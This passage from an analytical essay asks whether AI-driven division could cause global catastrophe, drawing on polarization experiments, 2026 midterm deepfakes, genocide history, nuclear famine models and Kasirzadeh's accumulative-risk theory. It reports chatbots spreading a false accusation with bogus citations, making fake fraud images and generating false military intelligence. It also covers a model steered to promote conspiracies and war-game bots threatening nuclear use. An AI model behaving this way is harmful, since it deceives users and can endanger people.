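The clearest evidence about hostility comes from experiments that changed which posts people saw. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,256 users of X for ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign. The participants installed a browser extension that sent posts from their feeds to a language model, which picked out those expressing hatred of the other party or hostility to democracy. The extension moved these posts down the feed for some participants and up for others.

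The researchers then asked participants how warmly they felt toward the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. People who saw fewer hostile posts became about two points warmer than a comparison group, and people who saw more became about two points colder. The researchers estimated that Americans' feelings about the other party had taken roughly three years to change by that much. Two points is still small on a 100-point scale, and the ten-day experiment was too short to show whether the effect would grow or fade. But it shows that software can raise or lower hostility just by reordering posts that humans wrote.

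The feeds people already use may not make them more hostile than they would otherwise be. Testing this requires comparing a real feed with a realistic alternative. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to either the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, *Nature*, 2026). Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions in a conservative direction on several subjects, including the war in Ukraine. Neither switching it on nor switching it off had a significant effect on affective polarization. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) also found no significant effect on affective polarization when they gave Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 election.

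These results are compatible because Piccardi and colleagues changed the amount of hostile material directly, whereas a chronological feed can also contain plenty of it. The comparison between an algorithm and no algorithm is more relevant to measuring how much division exists only because of AI, and it gives the argument little support.

But an experiment that changes one person's feed doesn't change anyone else's. If ranking software rewards angry posts, politicians and journalists may learn to write more of them, and then even people with chronological feeds would see an angrier conversation. The comparison group would share the harm, so the experiment could not detect it. This is a good reason to keep looking for such an effect, but the experiments are not evidence that it exists.

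The experiments therefore give more support to the claim that AI divides societies as a by-product than to the claim that people will use it to do so on purpose, which is the one at issue here. Software can change how hostile people feel by choosing what they see, while the evidence on AI-written propaganda is mostly about opinions rather than hostility. Someone who controlled a major platform could deliberately divide a society by changing how the platform ranks posts, without using fake accounts. A foreign propaganda office has no such control and has to compete for attention with everyone else.

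### What happened in the 2026 midterms

Before the 2024 American election, many people expected AI to flood it with fakes. According to the fact-checker PolitiFact, AI did not have an outsized role in spreading misinformation that year, and people who wanted to deceive voters mostly relied on older methods such as misrepresented or staged images. The midterm elections of November 2026 were a better test, because AI tools had improved greatly and campaigns were far more willing to use them.

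The Wesleyan Media Project, a group of political scientists who track campaign advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending in the 2024 election cycle on ads made or altered with AI. In May 2026, it knew of 33 such ads, with about $20 million spent on them. Its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) raised the count to 164 ads in early September, and Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reported 220 by mid-October. After the election, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) gave $187 million as the final total and reported that Republican-affiliated groups had produced 90 percent of the ads.

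The project finds ads by following news reports, looking for disclaimers and having its staff watch for signs of AI. It almost certainly misses many ads, since no federal law requires a disclaimer and only 27 percent of the ads counted by October had one. Some of the growth may reflect closer attention, because journalists and researchers were looking harder for AI ads in 2026 than in 2024.

However, the $187 million is what campaigns spent on showing the ads, and they would probably have spent much of it on other ads if AI had not existed. AdImpact, whose spending estimates the project uses, projected in 2025 that political advertising for the cycle would reach $10.8 billion, of which the AI ads would make up less than 2 percent. The count also includes everything from faked speeches to harmless backgrounds.

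Some of the ads were plainly hostile. One that Xinhua describes showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards that called for death to America and celebrated the attacks of September 11. Another showed James Fishback, a Republican primary candidate for governor of Florida, throwing a party where Iranian leaders attacked a Star of David with swords. An ad like the first could make viewers more suspicious of a whole community as well as of the candidate. But American campaigns made vicious ads long before AI, so the new ones should be judged by how much worse they were than the ads they replaced.

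Greenwood reports a survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants in which 95 percent of likely voters thought it unacceptable for a campaign to fake a video of an opponent saying something they never said. That disapproval might limit how often campaigns use fakes, but it could also make each discovered fake a new grievance against the side that made it.

#### The fake Talarico video

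Both domestic and foreign fakes targeted James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. One domestic ad used his real posts on X but faked video of him reading them aloud. The state's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, posted an image that seemed to show a female version of Talarico. PolitiFact ran the image through Google's Gemini, which identified most or all of it as made with Google's AI.

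The foreign attack came on October 20, the day after early voting began. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a video, probably AI-generated, in which a supposed student accused Talarico of sexual misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in the first day, before X suspended the account. Researchers, including the analysis company Graphika, linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group that specializes in videos of fake whistleblowers. The group had made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, in 2024.

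By the next morning, chatbots were passing the claim on. When NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, asked whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and the AI summary at the top of Google's search results all repeated the false accusation. The summary cited pages that did not mention it. Jessica Brandt, who wrote the council's article and previously led the American government's center on foreign influence, attributes this to a "data void". When a claim is new, reliable sources have not yet written about it, so a system that searches the web finds mostly the lie. Search engines have had this problem for years. Brandt isn't sure the Russians were targeting chatbots, and they may have benefited by accident.

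The episode is the best evidence from the midterms that AI can make a lie more convincing as well as easier to produce. A chatbot's answer looks more authoritative than a post by an unknown account, and Russian operators have sought that kind of borrowed credibility for a decade. They placed articles on real news sites in 2016, hired unsuspecting freelance journalists in 2020 and paid right-wing influencers in 2024. But the number of views doesn't measure how many people believed the video, and some of those who watched it lived outside Texas or already disliked Talarico. A false accusation against one politician is also mainly an attempt to change votes. It may deepen hatred between the parties, but view counts can't be used to tell whether it did.

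*Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (Bond, 2026) reported that Kremlin-backed groups had also returned to methods they had used in earlier elections to sow distrust and discord. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian effort, detected by OpenAI, whose operators used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and placed almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. This is clearly better than using fake accounts with no followers, because real outlets already have readers who trust them. Defenses had also weakened. Officials and other sources in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) said that the federal government was cooperating less with states and companies than before.

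#### Assessments after the vote

*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) summarizes research that scholars presented just before the election. The findings are less worrying than the Talarico case alone would suggest. Only 8 percent of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they had used a chatbot for information about the election. People who asked chatbots political questions mostly wanted facts, such as the date of the vote, and seldom asked whom to vote for. Kevin Greene of Princeton University found that chatbots correctly answered most questions about how, when and where to vote 92 to 95 percent of the time, but were less accurate in Spanish than in English or Chinese.

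The 8 percent figure understates how many people AI reached, because many voters saw AI-written answers without opening a chatbot. Xinhua reported that about two in five voters in the consultants' survey had received election details from an AI summary in a search engine. Only 1 percent of those surveyed called AI their most credible source.

Researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice tested six chatbots and found that they consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories. But most could not recognize AI-generated pictures, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves, and several agreed to make pictures of invented fraud, such as election workers stuffing ballot boxes. A chatbot might therefore tell one user that a conspiracy theory is false and make fake evidence for it at another's request.

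Election officials worried most about trust, which they regard as their most valuable asset. Counts of fakes, ads, views and chatbot errors can't show whether the campaign reduced that trust or made Americans more hostile toward one another. A proper test would follow the same voters through the campaign, as Eady and colleagues did for 2016, and compare those who saw more AI-made material with those who saw less. It would also need to include domestic ads, which had far more money behind them than any foreign operation is known to have had.

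### AI that reduces division

AI can also correct false beliefs, and some of the strongest results in this field show AI bringing people closer to the facts or to one another. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the drop was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker examined a sample of the model's claims and rated more than 99 percent of them true.

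The experiment suggests that people who believe conspiracy theories had often just not heard a good answer to their specific evidence. Many psychologists had thought that people hold these beliefs because they satisfy emotional needs, which would make facts nearly useless against them. Humans rarely have the patience or knowledge to give a good answer, but a chatbot can give one to anyone who asks.

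A follow-up study, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In it, 2,724 Americans discussed a theory they were unsure about with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was told to argue either for or against it. A version without safety restrictions raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and the ordinary version did nearly as well. Participants rated the chatbot more highly when it argued for the theory than when it argued against it. But a second conversation could undo the increase in belief, and telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories.

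Together, the two studies imply that chatbots' effect on shared facts depends heavily on how their makers set them up. The Brennan Center's results suggest that popular chatbots in 2026 mostly gave factual answers when users asked about election conspiracies. If most people use systems like these, AI could restore some of the common ground that social media feeds have worn away, which is roughly what Lanier hoped. But a government or company that wanted to reduce that common ground could change its chatbot's instructions without telling users.

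Other researchers have used AI as a mediator. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how free discussion can lead to agreement. It works in stages:

1. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion on a contested question.
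2. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common view.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system picks the one with the broadest predicted support.
4. Members criticize the winning draft, and the language model revises it in response.

The researchers tested the system with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and their views moved closer together after the discussions. The revised statements gave extra weight to critics in the minority rather than simply repeating the majority's opinion.

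People can agree on a statement without feeling goodwill toward each other, just as they can be persuaded without becoming hostile. An earlier experiment, *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), comes closer to measuring how people treat one another. It paired 1,574 people who disagreed about gun control for an online chat. In some pairs, an AI assistant suggested politer or more understanding ways for one person to phrase their messages. That person's partner reported a better conversation and more respect for the other side's right to its views. Positions on gun control changed little, whereas the chatbot experiments did shift opinions.

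Both the mediator and the assistant depend on people who are willing to talk. The participants had volunteered for a polite exercise in a country at peace, and someone who hates the other side has little reason to volunteer. A propagandist can put material into people's feeds without their consent. Schroeder and colleagues give two more reasons why well-meaning AI may not cancel out the malicious kind. Platforms tend to reward outrage and fear over careful argument, and people who want to help can't use deception or impersonation without giving up their principles.

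That asymmetry matters less for software that people already use every day. A platform could reduce hostile posts for all its users at once, as the experiment on X did for a few hundred, and the makers of popular chatbots could keep them accurate, without angry people having to volunteer. But companies would have to accept some cost to do either, and hostile posts may be profitable if they keep people scrolling.

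### Where the evidence is thinnest

Nearly all these experiments took place in the United States, Britain and a few other stable countries, while the danger of mass violence is greatest elsewhere. An effect too small to matter in a stable country could matter much more in a less stable one. The second paper by Schroeder and colleagues looks at Mali and Ethiopia, where armed conflict, weak trust in institutions and limits on the press make it hard for people to check a rumor. Fact-checkers in both countries face political pressure and sometimes avoid the most sensitive claims. One analysis of Ethiopian Facebook posts during the country's conflict found hostile language that may have reinforced ethnic divisions.

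Some conditions in these countries also limit what a swarm could do. Only 36 percent of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74 percent worldwide, and radio was the most widely used source of news in the 38 African countries that Afrobarometer surveyed in 2024 and 2025. AI systems have also had less training text in many African languages, which may make propaganda in those languages clumsier but can also weaken the software that detects it.

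A false story posted online can spread even where few people use the internet. Many journalists, politicians and religious leaders are online, and radio talk shows pick up what they post. By the time a rumor airs, it may have lost the clues that would have exposed it as fake, and a correction posted online may never reach the listeners.

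## How division could turn into mass death

Radio has already helped turn ethnic hatred into mass killing. In Rwanda in April 1994, extremists from the Hutu majority seized the government and organized the murder of the Tutsi minority. Between half a million and a million people died in about a hundred days. RTLM, a popular radio station the extremists had founded a year earlier, referred to Tutsi as cockroaches and called for their extermination.

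*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimated how much of the violence RTLM caused. The station's founders may have put their transmitters where people already supported them, so simply comparing villages with and without reception would be misleading. Yanagizawa-Drott instead used differences in reception caused by Rwanda's hills, which could block the signal to one village but not to a similar village nearby. He calculated from terrain maps how much of each village could receive the station, then compared villages within the same district, adjusting for their altitude and distance from the transmitter. He measured violence by the number of people whom local courts later prosecuted in each of 1,065 villages.

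Villages with better RTLM reception had more killers. By his estimate, the station led about 51,000 people to take part, 10 percent of all participants. Reception of another station that did not call for killing made no difference, so the effect came from RTLM's message rather than from having a radio signal.

RTLM had its largest effect on organized killers. It accounted for more than a quarter (about 22,000) of the roughly 77,000 people prosecuted for organized violence, mostly by militias, but only about 7 percent of the roughly 430,000 prosecuted for less organized attacks. Militias probably did most of the killing, so the station may have caused more than 10 percent of the deaths. Most of the people it drew into militias joined because a neighboring village had reception, even if their own did not. This fits interviews in which perpetrators said the broadcasts won over a few local leaders,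 who then recruited others face to face.

The station stirred up hatred, but it also made clear that the new government wanted Tutsi dead and would not punish anyone for killing them or taking their property. It threatened Hutus who refused to take part, and the threat was real, since militias and the army killed thousands of moderate Hutus. An AI-run account could spread the same hatred, but it could not credibly promise that murder would go unpunished unless a government backed it.

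Rwanda was also already at war with a Tutsi-led rebel army, and someone had just shot down the president's plane. The political scientist Scott Straus argues that the broadcasts mattered only "in a broader context of violence". Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* describes this point as compatible with Yanagizawa-Drott's result. That result comes from comparing villages that were all in the middle of a genocide, so it can't show that a radio station could start one in a country at peace.

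### Facebook in Myanmar

Social media played a similar part in Myanmar in 2017, when the army attacked the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and drove more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported a year later that genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity had taken place. The mission called the role of social media in spreading hate speech "significant", according to Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018). Its chair, Marzuki Darusman, had gone further a few months earlier, saying that social media had a "determining role" in the conflict and that in Myanmar "social media is Facebook", according to TIME.

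The mission did not compare places with and without Facebook, so its findings offer no figure comparable to the 10 percent from Rwanda. They do support the idea that software can spread hatred as a by-product, because Facebook's ranking system helped decide which posts people saw. But people also used the platform to spread hatred deliberately. A later UN investigation, the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, examined 43 Facebook pages from the second half of 2017 in *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) to establish how the Myanmar military had helped spread hate speech.

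In both Rwanda and Myanmar, the people spreading hatred had soldiers or militias ready to act on it. Yanagizawa-Drott cites research across many countries finding that conflicts are much more likely to turn into political mass killing when the ruling elite makes the persecution of a group its official ideology. Media can make mass violence worse, and AI could help a murderous government produce more propaganda in more languages. It is unclear how much more violence this would cause, because Rwanda's extremists and Myanmar's army already had ways to spread hatred.

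### How many people support violence?

Fears about AI and division often concern the United States, where the government still prosecutes political murder. Polls there have put support for political violence at between 8 and 40 percent. *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues, 2022) argues that most of this support comes from bad survey questions.

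Pollsters often ask respondents how far violence by their own party is justified, and offer five answers from "not at all" to "a great deal". Researchers have counted the last four as support, so someone who clicks at random has an 80 percent chance of being counted as a supporter of violence. In one of the studies, 31 percent of respondents failed an attention check. If all of them had answered at random and everyone else had rejected violence, the poll would still have shown 25 percent support. The question also doesn't define "violence", so respondents have to guess what it means.

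Westwood and colleagues instead described specific crimes to 4,904 people across four experiments, and checked whether each person was paying attention by asking which state the crime happened in. Their median estimate of support for partisan violence was 2.9 percent, compared with 18.5 percent in earlier work. The estimate stayed below 7 percent even under generous assumptions about the people who weren't paying attention. Nearly everyone wanted the attacker to face criminal charges, even though the first survey began two days after a crowd stormed the US Capitol in January 2021.

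Other studies have found similar figures. *Uncommon and nonpartisan* (2024) found that 3 percent of Americans supported assault for partisan reasons and 1.7 percent supported murder. In *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), from Ohio State University's IDEA, Ryan Kennedy's team used AI to ask people follow-up questions about their answers and also found much less support than ordinary polls do.

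*Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025* reports a much higher figure. In that project's 2024 survey, 26.2 percent of respondents thought violence was usually or always justifiable for at least one of 17 political goals. This figure is higher partly because respondents counted as supporters if they thought violence was justifiable for any one of the goals. Only 3.6 percent strongly agreed that the country needed a civil war to set things right.

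Low public support for political murder doesn't rule out mass death, because a few people can do most of the killing. If 1.7 percent of American adults support political murder, that is more than four million people. The Rwandans later prosecuted for organized violence were only about 1 percent of the population. But saying that a murder is acceptable is much easier than committing one, and Rwanda's militias had weapons, leaders and the government's support. Americans who favor political murder have nothing like that, and the United States recorded only 48 incidents of political violence in 2019.

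So the danger depends largely on whether hostility can weaken the courts, elections and habits of restraint that stop the few from acting. Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023), in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*, doubt that hostility can do this by itself. In five experiments with 12,341 people, they changed how much participants disliked the other party by as much as American feelings had changed in three decades. This affected general attitudes to people on the other side, but they found no evidence that it changed many political outcomes, such as support for democratic norms. By comparison, the ten-day experiment that reordered posts on X changed people's feelings by only about three years' worth.

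*How Affective Polarization Undermines Support for Democratic Norms* (Kingzette, Druckman and colleagues, 2021) argues the opposite, and a newer experiment in nine democracies supports its argument outside the United States. In that experiment, described in the University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?*, researchers asked some participants to name three things they had in common with their political opponents. The exercise reduced hostility by 3 to 10 points on a 100-point scale. It also made people less willing to discriminate against opponents, more willing to compromise and more supportive of democratic principles.

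The exercise had no effect in the United States. Lars Erik Berntzen, one of the researchers, suggests that American polarization may be too high for an experiment to reduce, and that some Americans have wrongly concluded that polarization is harmless because the method doesn't work there. His explanation may account for some null results, but not those of Broockman and colleagues, whose methods did change hostility. Hostility probably weakens democratic attitudes in some countries, but the size of that effect is hard to convert into a risk of violence. All these studies measured survey answers, and none followed a society long enough to see whether its institutions failed.

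### Why a global catastrophe has to cross borders

The Rwandan genocide killed about a tenth of the country's population, but even the highest estimate of the death toll barely reaches one million, the threshold for a mass-casualty event. According to figures that Yanagizawa-Drott cites, nearly fifty genocides and political mass killings since 1945 have killed as many as 22 million noncombatants, an average of less than half a million each. Their combined toll is less than 3 percent of the more than 800 million deaths that would count as a global catastrophe.

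Civil wars have killed more people, but still too few to reach the threshold. The Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, probably the deadliest civil war in history, killed perhaps 20 to 30 million people, or about 2 percent of humanity at the time. Only India and China have more than 800 million inhabitants, so a civil war confined to any other country would fall short of the threshold even if it killed everyone there.

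A catastrophe that starts with division would therefore have to spread across borders, and there are few ways it could kill so many people within a few years. A war between great powers could do it without nuclear weapons, but it would have to kill more than three times the share of humanity that World War II did. Nuclear weapons would make such a death toll much easier to reach. An engineered pandemic could also reach it if the disease were considerably deadlier than the 1918 influenza, which killed perhaps 50 million people.

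Group hatred is a poor explanation for why anyone would release such a disease, because a contagious germ also infects the attacker's own people. It better suits someone who doesn't care who dies than someone who wants one group to defeat another. But a government might build one as a threat and then release it by accident or in desperation, and hostility between countries would then be part of the cause.

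Division could lead to a great-power war in two main ways. A government might start a foreign conflict to unite an angry population, although political scientists have found only mixed evidence that leaders do this. Or propaganda might make people hate a rival country so much that backing down in a crisis would be too politically damaging for their own leaders. Neither makes war inevitable, since the United States and the Soviet Union were bitter enemies for four decades and never fought each other directly on a large scale.

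Once a serious great-power war starts, it is much easier to see how it could become a catastrophe. By poppinfresh's estimates, more than a quarter of such wars would become deadlier than World War II.

### Famine after a nuclear war

Most of the deaths from a large nuclear war might come from hunger in countries that no bomb had hit. Burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, where rain could not wash it out. The soot would block sunlight for years, and the colder, shorter growing seasons would ruin harvests around the world.

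Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues (2022) modeled this chain in the journal *Nature Food*, from the soot through the climate to crops, fisheries and livestock. Three of their scenarios show how quickly the toll rises:

| War | Weapons used | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smaller war | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, larger war | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
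| United States and Russia | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The smaller war between India and Pakistan would kill several times as many people as World War II, but well under a tenth of humanity. The larger one would kill more than a tenth. On these figures, India and Pakistan could cause a global catastrophe by themselves, even though most people don't count either among the leading great powers.

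The famine estimates depend heavily on how much soot reaches the upper atmosphere. Jon Reisner and colleagues (2018), at Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulated a war with 100 nuclear weapons and found that most of the soot would stay low enough for rain to remove it, with little lasting effect on the climate. Supporters of the famine estimates reply that the simulation assumed too little fuel in the burning city. Nobody can settle this by experiment, and the cities that might be hit differ in how much there is to burn.

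Later work has mostly looked at the effects on food. *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* (Yuning Shi and colleagues, 2025) modeled corn alone and found that world production would fall by about 7 percent in the scenario with the least soot and about 80 percent in the one with the most. Switching to varieties that ripen faster in the cold would recover some of the loss, if farmers had the seed.

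Xia and colleagues also assumed that countries would stop trading food, so a country with a surplus would keep it while people starved elsewhere. Fewer people would die if countries kept trading and switched quickly to cold-tolerant crops. The death toll therefore depends partly on how well the survivors cooperate, and hostility that leads to war could also cause more deaths afterward.

### Could the survivors rebuild?

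Even the worst of these scenarios leaves more than a billion people alive. Whether it becomes an existential catastrophe depends on what they and their descendants can do.

Ord argues in *The Precipice* that the survivors of a modern disaster would probably rebuild. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans, and European civilization survived. Isolated peoples have independently developed civilization at least seven times, starting with far less than these survivors would have. The survivors would inherit domesticated crops and animals, many books, and iron in things like old railings, which is easier to reuse than to smelt from ore.

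William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) also considers recovery likely, but warns that a lack of accessible coal could make it harder. The first industrial revolution ran on coal that people could reach with simple tools, and much of that coal is gone. Ord had already argued that abandoned mines and stockpiles would be easier to use than eighteenth-century coal seams were. That argument becomes weaker as people burn more of the remaining coal before a disaster.

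The historical examples are also an imperfect guide because regions that recovered from disasters usually had undamaged neighbors to trade with or get help from, and a worldwide collapse would leave few of those. Early civilizations developed without outside help, but they took thousands of years and had an unusually stable climate. Survivors might still have nuclear weapons and reasons to use them. These problems could slow recovery or affect what kind of society results, but they don't show that recovery would be impossible, so a global catastrophe caused by division would probably not be existential.

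### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, an AI error nearly caused a confrontation between two nuclear powers, according to CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, September 2026). During the American war with Iran, a false report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program.

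Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, sets out what happened:

1. An analyst in Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which then went out to other parts of the military.
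4. The military sent aircraft into the air, and armed personnel prepared to board the ship.
5. Officials looked more closely at the intelligence, found the error and called off the operation.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not find out what the ship was really carrying. One source said the episode "almost started a war", but war would have required China to answer the boarding with force and the United States to respond in kind. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors found none, which led to an angry diplomatic dispute.

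The incident is better evidence about how errors spread than about how wars start. A chatbot's mistake became more convincing when AI put it in the format that officers trusted, and forces began to move before anyone checked the source. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns of this kind of false confidence. AI may shape the information that leaders receive, and so affect a decision about nuclear weapons without controlling any of them.

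Checks may also become harder to maintain. TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* notes that analysts reportedly face growing pressure to publish reports faster with AI, and that officials told CNN of other errors. According to Schuler, the military has no single standard for verifying what AI produces. There is also some reason to doubt AI advice in a crisis. Euronews' *AI on the battlefield* (2026) mentions a King's College London study in which chatbots playing a war game almost always threatened to use nuclear weapons. A threat in a game is very different from a real launch, but leaders who asked such a system for options might get more aggressive ones than their staff would offer.

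TechSpot suggests that military action based on AI errors may be a more immediate danger than rogue AI. Even if that is right, it does not support the claim about division, because nobody caused the error deliberately and the two countries already distrusted each other.

Someone who did want to divide them could exploit the same weakness. The chatbot drew partly on public information, and pro-Russian websites already seem to publish articles mainly for AI systems to take in. A third country could plant false shipping records, hoping an analyst's chatbot would find them. A war that began this way would count as AI-driven division, but there is no evidence that anyone planted anything in this case.

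### Failing to stop a threat from elsewhere

Division can also contribute to mass death without making anyone violent. A divided world might fail to stop a pandemic, or some other danger, that a more united one would have contained. This could happen even if few people support political murder, because people don't trust the officials who tell them to take a vaccine or because governments hide outbreaks from their rivals.

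Covid provides some evidence. Jacob Wallace, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and Jason Schwartz (2023), in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, studied deaths among registered voters in Florida and Ohio. Once all adults could get a vaccine, the rate of excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) was 43 percent higher among Republicans than among Democrats. The gap had been small before then. The researchers did not know which voters were vaccinated, but the timing suggests that political differences over vaccines cost lives. The nine-country experiment is also consistent with this path, because people who became less hostile were more willing to compromise.

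Hostility does not always prevent cooperation, though. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox in the late 1970s, even while they were aiming thousands of nuclear weapons at each other. They had a shared interest and plenty of time, whereas governments facing a fast-moving pandemic would have much less time to overcome their distrust.

This path needs a separate threat, and AI-driven division is responsible only for the deaths it adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next ten years carry a 2 percent chance of a disease that could kill a tenth of humanity. A united world would fail to stop it 30 percent of the time, today's divided world 50 percent, and a world that AI had divided further 55 percent. Division would then add half a percentage point to the risk of a global catastrophe, but AI would account for only a tenth of a point.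 AI's share would be larger if it also made the disease easier to create, but that would be a different kind of misuse.

### The weakest link

On the violent path, the least likely step toward global catastrophe is the one from hatred or killing inside a country to a war between nuclear powers. Rwanda shows that propaganda can add to mass killing where a government wants the killing to happen, and a large nuclear war could plausibly starve a tenth of humanity. But none of the nearly fifty genocides and political mass killings since 1945 set off a nuclear war, although many involved far more hatred than any experiment on AI has produced. Propaganda would be more dangerous if it reached people in two nuclear-armed countries already in a crisis, such as India and Pakistan, because it could directly affect whether their leaders felt able to back down.

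## Slow collapse and conflict over AI itself

Hatred inside one country rarely leads to war between nuclear powers, so any theory that needs this step is weak there. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh offers a theory that doesn't need it. She argues that many different harms from AI could wear society down together, so that no single conflict has to do all the damage. Her 2025 article in *Philosophical Studies* contrasts two hypotheses:

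- Under the decisive hypothesis, the danger comes from sudden, large-scale events, caused by superintelligent AI, that kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. A takeover is the standard example.
- Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

She compares the second hypothesis to climate change, in which each emission is minor but the total may do irreversible damage. To explain how small harms could add up, she borrows four stages from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another:

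1. Perturbation: something small goes wrong, such as a bug in one AI model.
2. Propagation: the fault spreads to other systems that depend on the first.
3. Cascade: the effects grow as they spread, because each system builds on the last one's errors or takes on the load of those that have failed.
4. Transition: the whole network passes a threshold and changes abruptly, like a glass that shatters under rising pressure.

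Power grids are one of her examples, and the August 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada fits all four stages. A software bug silenced the alarms at an Ohio power company, so its operators didn't notice that lines were failing. Other lines took on the extra load and failed too, until about 50 million people had no electricity. Most had it back within two days, so even a very large cascade isn't necessarily permanent.

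Kasirzadeh applies the stages to three "subsystems" of the world: the economy, politics and the military. AI may replace office workers and widen inequality, which affects politics. Governments may use AI to watch their citizens, and may watch them more closely when they resist. Military uses of AI change relations between countries, and rivalry gives each country a reason to build more military AI.

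### The perfect storm of 2040

Her main illustration is a "perfect storm" scenario set in 2040, which combines manipulation by AI, insecurity, surveillance that erodes trust, economic upheaval and rights violations. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Criminals hijack household devices to attack power grids, while small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier germs. American-led and Chinese-led blocs have separate technology and financial systems, much like the two sides of Harari's Silicon Curtain.

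The world survives all this until a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, financial markets collapse, and riots follow. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to organize a joint response, and civilization may never recover.

The disaster starts with a technical failure that cuts the power, not with division. Years of fake videos and targeted propaganda have already made people distrust one another, but this distrust becomes lethal only after the power fails, when it leads to widespread unrest and makes order harder to restore. A milder form of the same effect appeared during Covid, when political differences over vaccines probably led to deaths.

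Even if this scenario came true, it would only partly support the claim that division is the greater danger. A united society could also suffer mass unemployment, intrusive surveillance and a cyberattack. Kasirzadeh also doesn't say who launches the attack. If people did, the catastrophe would be misuse made worse by division, but if an AI system did it to gain power for itself, the blackout could be the first step in a takeover.

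### What the theory shows

The article makes a good case that AI could contribute to an existential catastrophe in ways other than takeover. It also shows why it can be a mistake to treat propaganda, job losses and surveillance as separate problems, each too small to matter. If each makes the others worse, they are much more likely to occur together than it seems.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the five problems in the scenario has a 30 percent chance of becoming severe. If they are independent, the chance that all five become severe is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 percent. Now suppose that the first has a 30 percent chance, and that each of the others has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones are severe. The chance of all five is then 0.3 × 0.8⁴, or about 12 percent, roughly fifty times as high. The result depends heavily on how strongly the problems are connected, which nobody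 has measured.

Kasirzadeh leaves it to other work to determine where the critical thresholds lie, and proposes computer simulations to test the hypothesis further. The 2040 scenario is an illustration, so its figures for jobs and wealth are not forecasts. She sees no prior reason to consider an accumulative collapse less likely than a decisive catastrophe. That may be so, but the lack of a reason to rank the two hypotheses is not evidence that they are equally likely.

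An accumulative collapse might not be existential. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity, and answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid showed. Interconnection explains how a collapse could spread everywhere, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. Ord's reasons for expecting recovery apply here too, so the theory explains a global catastrophe better than an existential one.

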